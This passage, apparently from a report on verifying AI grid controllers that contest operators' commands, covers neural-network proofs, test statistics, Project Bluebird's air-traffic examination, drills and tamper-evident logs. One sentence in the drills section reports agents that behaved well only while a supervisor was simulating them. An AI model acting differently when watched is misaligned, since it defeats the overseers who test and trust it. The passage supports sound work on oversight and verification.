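Engineers can prove that software follows a rule such as "contest any command that breaks N-1 unless the operator has recorded a reason", but they need evidence other than proof to show that the rule picks out the objections a good colleague would make.

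### Proofs about the network itself

Researchers have also proved properties of neural networks directly. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained networks to classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe, in most cases by the N-1 rule. Each neuron in these networks has two modes. It outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, so a solver can search the combinations of modes for an input that changes the classification. If it finds none within a given range, this proves that the classification stays the same for every input in that range, including untested ones.

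Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used small neural networks, with three layers of 50 neurons for a grid of 9 buses (connection points, roughly equivalent to substations) and four layers of 100 for a grid of 162. The solver had found no answer for the larger network after 50 minutes. The problem became manageable when they retrained that network with only a fifth of its connections.

A proof of this kind establishes what the network will answer, but the answer may still be wrong. One of the 9-bus networks provably classified the grid as safe whenever all its inputs were in the lowest 32.7 per cent of their ranges, although the grid was safe only up to about 31.7 per cent. Finding such errors can help improve the network. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used the solver to find 1,152 misleading examples and added them to the training data, and accuracy on new cases rose from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent.

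A network can also have high overall accuracy and still make the errors that matter most for deference. One network for a 14-bus grid was 99.8 per cent accurate, but nearly all the test cases were unsafe, and it classified 3 of the 15 safe ones as unsafe. A controller that relied on it would object needlessly to one safe state in five.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, extended such proofs to grids of 57 to 793 buses. Their networks have three layers of 75 to 250 neurons and estimate the cheapest safe way to run the power plants. Instead of searching every combination, their method draws simple upper and lower bounds around the network's output and splits the problem into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. They also trained some networks with a penalty on the calculated worst case. For one type of network on the largest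 grid, the voltage results were:

| Training | Largest violation in 5,000 tests | Proved upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% of nominal voltage | 5,300% |
| With a penalty on the worst case | 5% | 35% |

The 5,300 per cent figure is physically meaningless and shows only that the method could rule out almost nothing. After the special training, the true worst case lies between 5 and 35 per cent. At 35 per cent, a 400-kilovolt grid would be 140 kilovolts outside its permitted range. The results were better on the smallest grid, where Giraud and colleagues proved that one network would never overload a line.

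These proofs cover demand between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal level on a grid with a fixed layout. An operator who opens a line changes the layout, so the proof no longer applies just when a deference policy has to act. Guarantees are even harder to prove for faster events. *Closing the Loop* (2022) found a full dynamic model of an offshore wind hub too intractable for worst-case guarantees over its whole range. Language-model agents are vastly larger than any of these neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems as out of reach and recommends checks during operation to complement testing and proof.

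### How many tests are enough?

Where proof isn't possible, a company can count failures. If a controller fails in a share *p* of conflicts, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. For large *n*, the result is very close to

*p* = 3/*n*

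Giraud and colleagues' test set has 5,000 cases. Passing that many tests without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a policy fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,700 cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one real conflict a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 58 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 577 years |

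A single failure raises the last requirement from 30,000 tests to about 47,000. If twenty companies used the same controller and pooled their records, they would still need 29 years, and any retraining in that time would restart the count.

Simulation makes it practical to run this many tests. If each conflict takes a minute to simulate, 100 computers can run 30,000 in five hours. But thirty scenarios with a thousand small variations each aren't 30,000 independent tests. And if 1 per cent of the 30,000 scenarios take place in a storm, the controller has faced only 300 storms, and its failure rate in storms could still be 1 per cent. A company should therefore set a separate target for each dangerous condition.

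The bound also applies only to the simulated world. Project Bluebird, a British research project on AI for air traffic control, shows one way to check how closely that world matches reality. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes how the team replayed instructions from real trainees' exercises in its own simulator and compared the flight paths with those from the training college's simulator. In the three exercises used for the final test, between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within half the required separation (2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet) of their paths in the college's simulator. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand.

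A grid company could replay a year of switching commands and compare the simulated power flows with the telemetry. This would test the simulator's physics but not its model of the operators. If the simulated operators never received phone calls, no number of successful runs would show how the controller responds to news from a repair crew.

### Examining a controller like a trainee

Project Bluebird's main contribution is an examination called Machine Basic Training, which tests software on exercises from the five-month course that NATS, the British air traffic service, gives all its new trainees. Developers have access to about 30 practice exercises, but the final tests are hidden from them. In the three half-hour final tests, the software directs simulated aircraft while an instructor watches.

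The instructor scores each competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes down the evidence for each score. A certified assessor then reads the reports and grades each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The software needs a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass. The project tested two agents, neither of which is a learned controller. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimiser to search for efficient flight paths.

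| Agent and test date | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The safety grades show that an examiner can catch unsafe decisions that a count of failures would miss. In the exercises that the assessors' comments describe, neither agent let two aircraft come too close, so both would have passed a test based only on outcomes. The assessors failed them because they had not *ensured* separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they say nothing further. Hawk failed to do this six times and also gave one unsafe instruction. This standard resembles the N-1 rule, under which a decision is also judged by what could happen next.

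After the assessor's written comments criticised Hawk's short-term planning, the developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, and its planning grade improved.

Such grades mean little unless examiners agree. The team had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.59 and 0.64 on two scales where 1 is perfect. This is far better than chance, and they agreed about as well on agents as on trainees. But they still disagreed enough that a company shouldn't approve a controller on one instructor's opinion.

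The biggest gap for deference is that the examination leaves out communication and human factors, two of the course's six competencies and the skills a deference policy depends on. The agents send instructions directly to the simulator, so nobody assesses how they speak to a pilot or respond to a request. Their agreements with neighbouring sectors are fixed in advance, and the examination doesn't cover negotiating with those sectors to resolve a conflict.

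A power company could test a controller's deference policy by having an instructor play the operator. In one exercise, the instructor would order the controller to open a line, which would violate the N-1 security criterion. When the controller objected, the instructor would explain that the line had a cracked insulator. In a second exercise, the instructor would give the same order but answer the objection with "just do it". In a third, the order would be unusual but comply with N-1. Examiners would score whether the controller objected in time, gave the right reason, accepted a good explanation, and escalated when it didn't get one.

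### Running in parallel, then with more authority

The safest test on a real grid is parallel running, in which the controller receives the live telemetry and the operators' commands and records how it would have responded. It has no link to the equipment, and the operators don't see its responses. Engineers later judge the commands without knowing which ones the controller would have contested, so that its responses don't influence their judgment.

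Parallel running measures needless objections well. If operators give 10,000 commands in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and the controller would have contested 100 of the sound ones, its rate of needless objections is probably between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. Missed dangers are much harder to measure. Even if the controller caught all 20 dangerous commands, it might still miss as many as 14 per cent of such commands in the long run. Parallel running also can't show how operators would react to an objection, because they never see one.

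The company can then extend the controller's authority in stages. The controller might start by contesting commands for planned maintenance in one region, where there is time to correct a mistake. Later it could contest commands everywhere, then escalate, and finally hold a command for a few minutes. The company should write down the conditions for each step beforehand, including those for withdrawing authority. Otherwise managers might give the controller more authority after a year in which it faced few or no dangerous commands.

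Sharma (2026), in *Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks*, proposes a related scheme for telecom networks that matches the amount of checking to how critical a decision is. Software carries out the least critical decisions and only logs them. More critical decisions must stay within fixed bounds, pass a check by an independent agent, or be agreed on by several agents.

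Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they all run the same model. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in mission-critical engineering, notes that the main concern about shared failures in digital nuclear controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. A conventional power-flow solver is therefore a better check on a switching command than another copy of the controller.

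### Drills and records

Real conflicts are rare, so the company has to stage them. In a training simulator, an instructor can enter a dangerous command without warning and see whether the controller objects and what the operator then does. On live equipment, a fixed gate would have to discard every planted command, whatever the controller did. The drills should look like ordinary operation to the controller, since some of Langlois and Everitt's agents behaved well only while a supervisor was simulating them.

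Drills can also test the operators by planting false objections to sound commands. Together, the two types of drill measure *q* and *r*, whose values were assumed in the earlier cost model. If operators correct 40 of 50 dangerous commands after an objection, *q* is about 0.8. If false objections lead them to drop 15 of 50 sound commands, *r* is about 0.3.

A supervisor can test handovers by switching the controller off without notice on a quiet shift and timing how long the crew takes to regain full control. The company should also track how many of its operators have taken part in such a test in the past year.

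All of this depends on logs that record, for each disputed command, the telemetry, the controller version, the simulation result, the exact objection, the operator's answer, and the action the equipment took. Al-Refai and colleagues also recommend versioned policies and tamper-evident logs. Each entry in such a log can include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry leaves a trace.

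A simple test is to pick ten disputes from last year and see how many an engineer who wasn't there can reconstruct. If the expert Wilden quotes is right, most utilities would do badly.

### After each update

A retrained controller is statistically a new one, so its old record is only a rough guide to how it will behave. The 30,000 simulations can be repeated overnight, but repeating the examination and the drills takes weeks of people's time. This is a good reason to update the controller a few times a year instead of every week.

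Comparing the two versions directly can save some of that effort. If they respond differently in only 40 of the 30,000 scenarios, engineers can review all 40. Some scenarios should stay hidden from the developers, as NATS's final tests do, because a controller trained on a test may pass it without having improved.

The system's design affects how much verification the company has to repeat for a new version of the controller. If a shield meets Wan and colleagues' conditions, its guarantee carries over to the new version, so engineers don't have to redo that proof. They still have to retest whether the controller objects to the right commands. They also have to retest after changes to the grid, even when the software stays the same, because a new power line changes the flows that the shield predicts and a new telephone system can break the escalation path.

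### What regulators ask for

Aviation has made the most progress. *GURU* reports that guidance from the European and American aviation regulators places learned components in a development process with independent verification, and that the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard. It also reports that the nuclear regulator NRC expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. That expectation would favour a conventional solver as the final check on a reactor's controls.

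Britain's Civil Aviation Authority sets the legal requirements behind the NATS course, but they apply to human trainees. Project Bluebird plans to discuss a more formal framework for software with the authority. Until one exists, an agent that passed Machine Basic Training would not be licensed to direct aircraft.

Grid regulators are further behind. NERC's development plan contains no project on AI in control rooms. Walton reports that New York has audited utilities' use of AI, but an audit isn't an approval test. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require human oversight of some controllers, but it sets no maximum rate for missed or needless objections. Al-Refai and colleagues found that power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks all lack a standard way to evaluate trust, have little formal verification or monitoring during operation, and have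 inadequate human oversight. They propose graded certification like that in aviation and the car industry, where the required evidence grows with the harm a failure could do. On a grid, a controller that only suggests cheaper redispatch could then qualify with far less evidence than one that can hold an operator's command.
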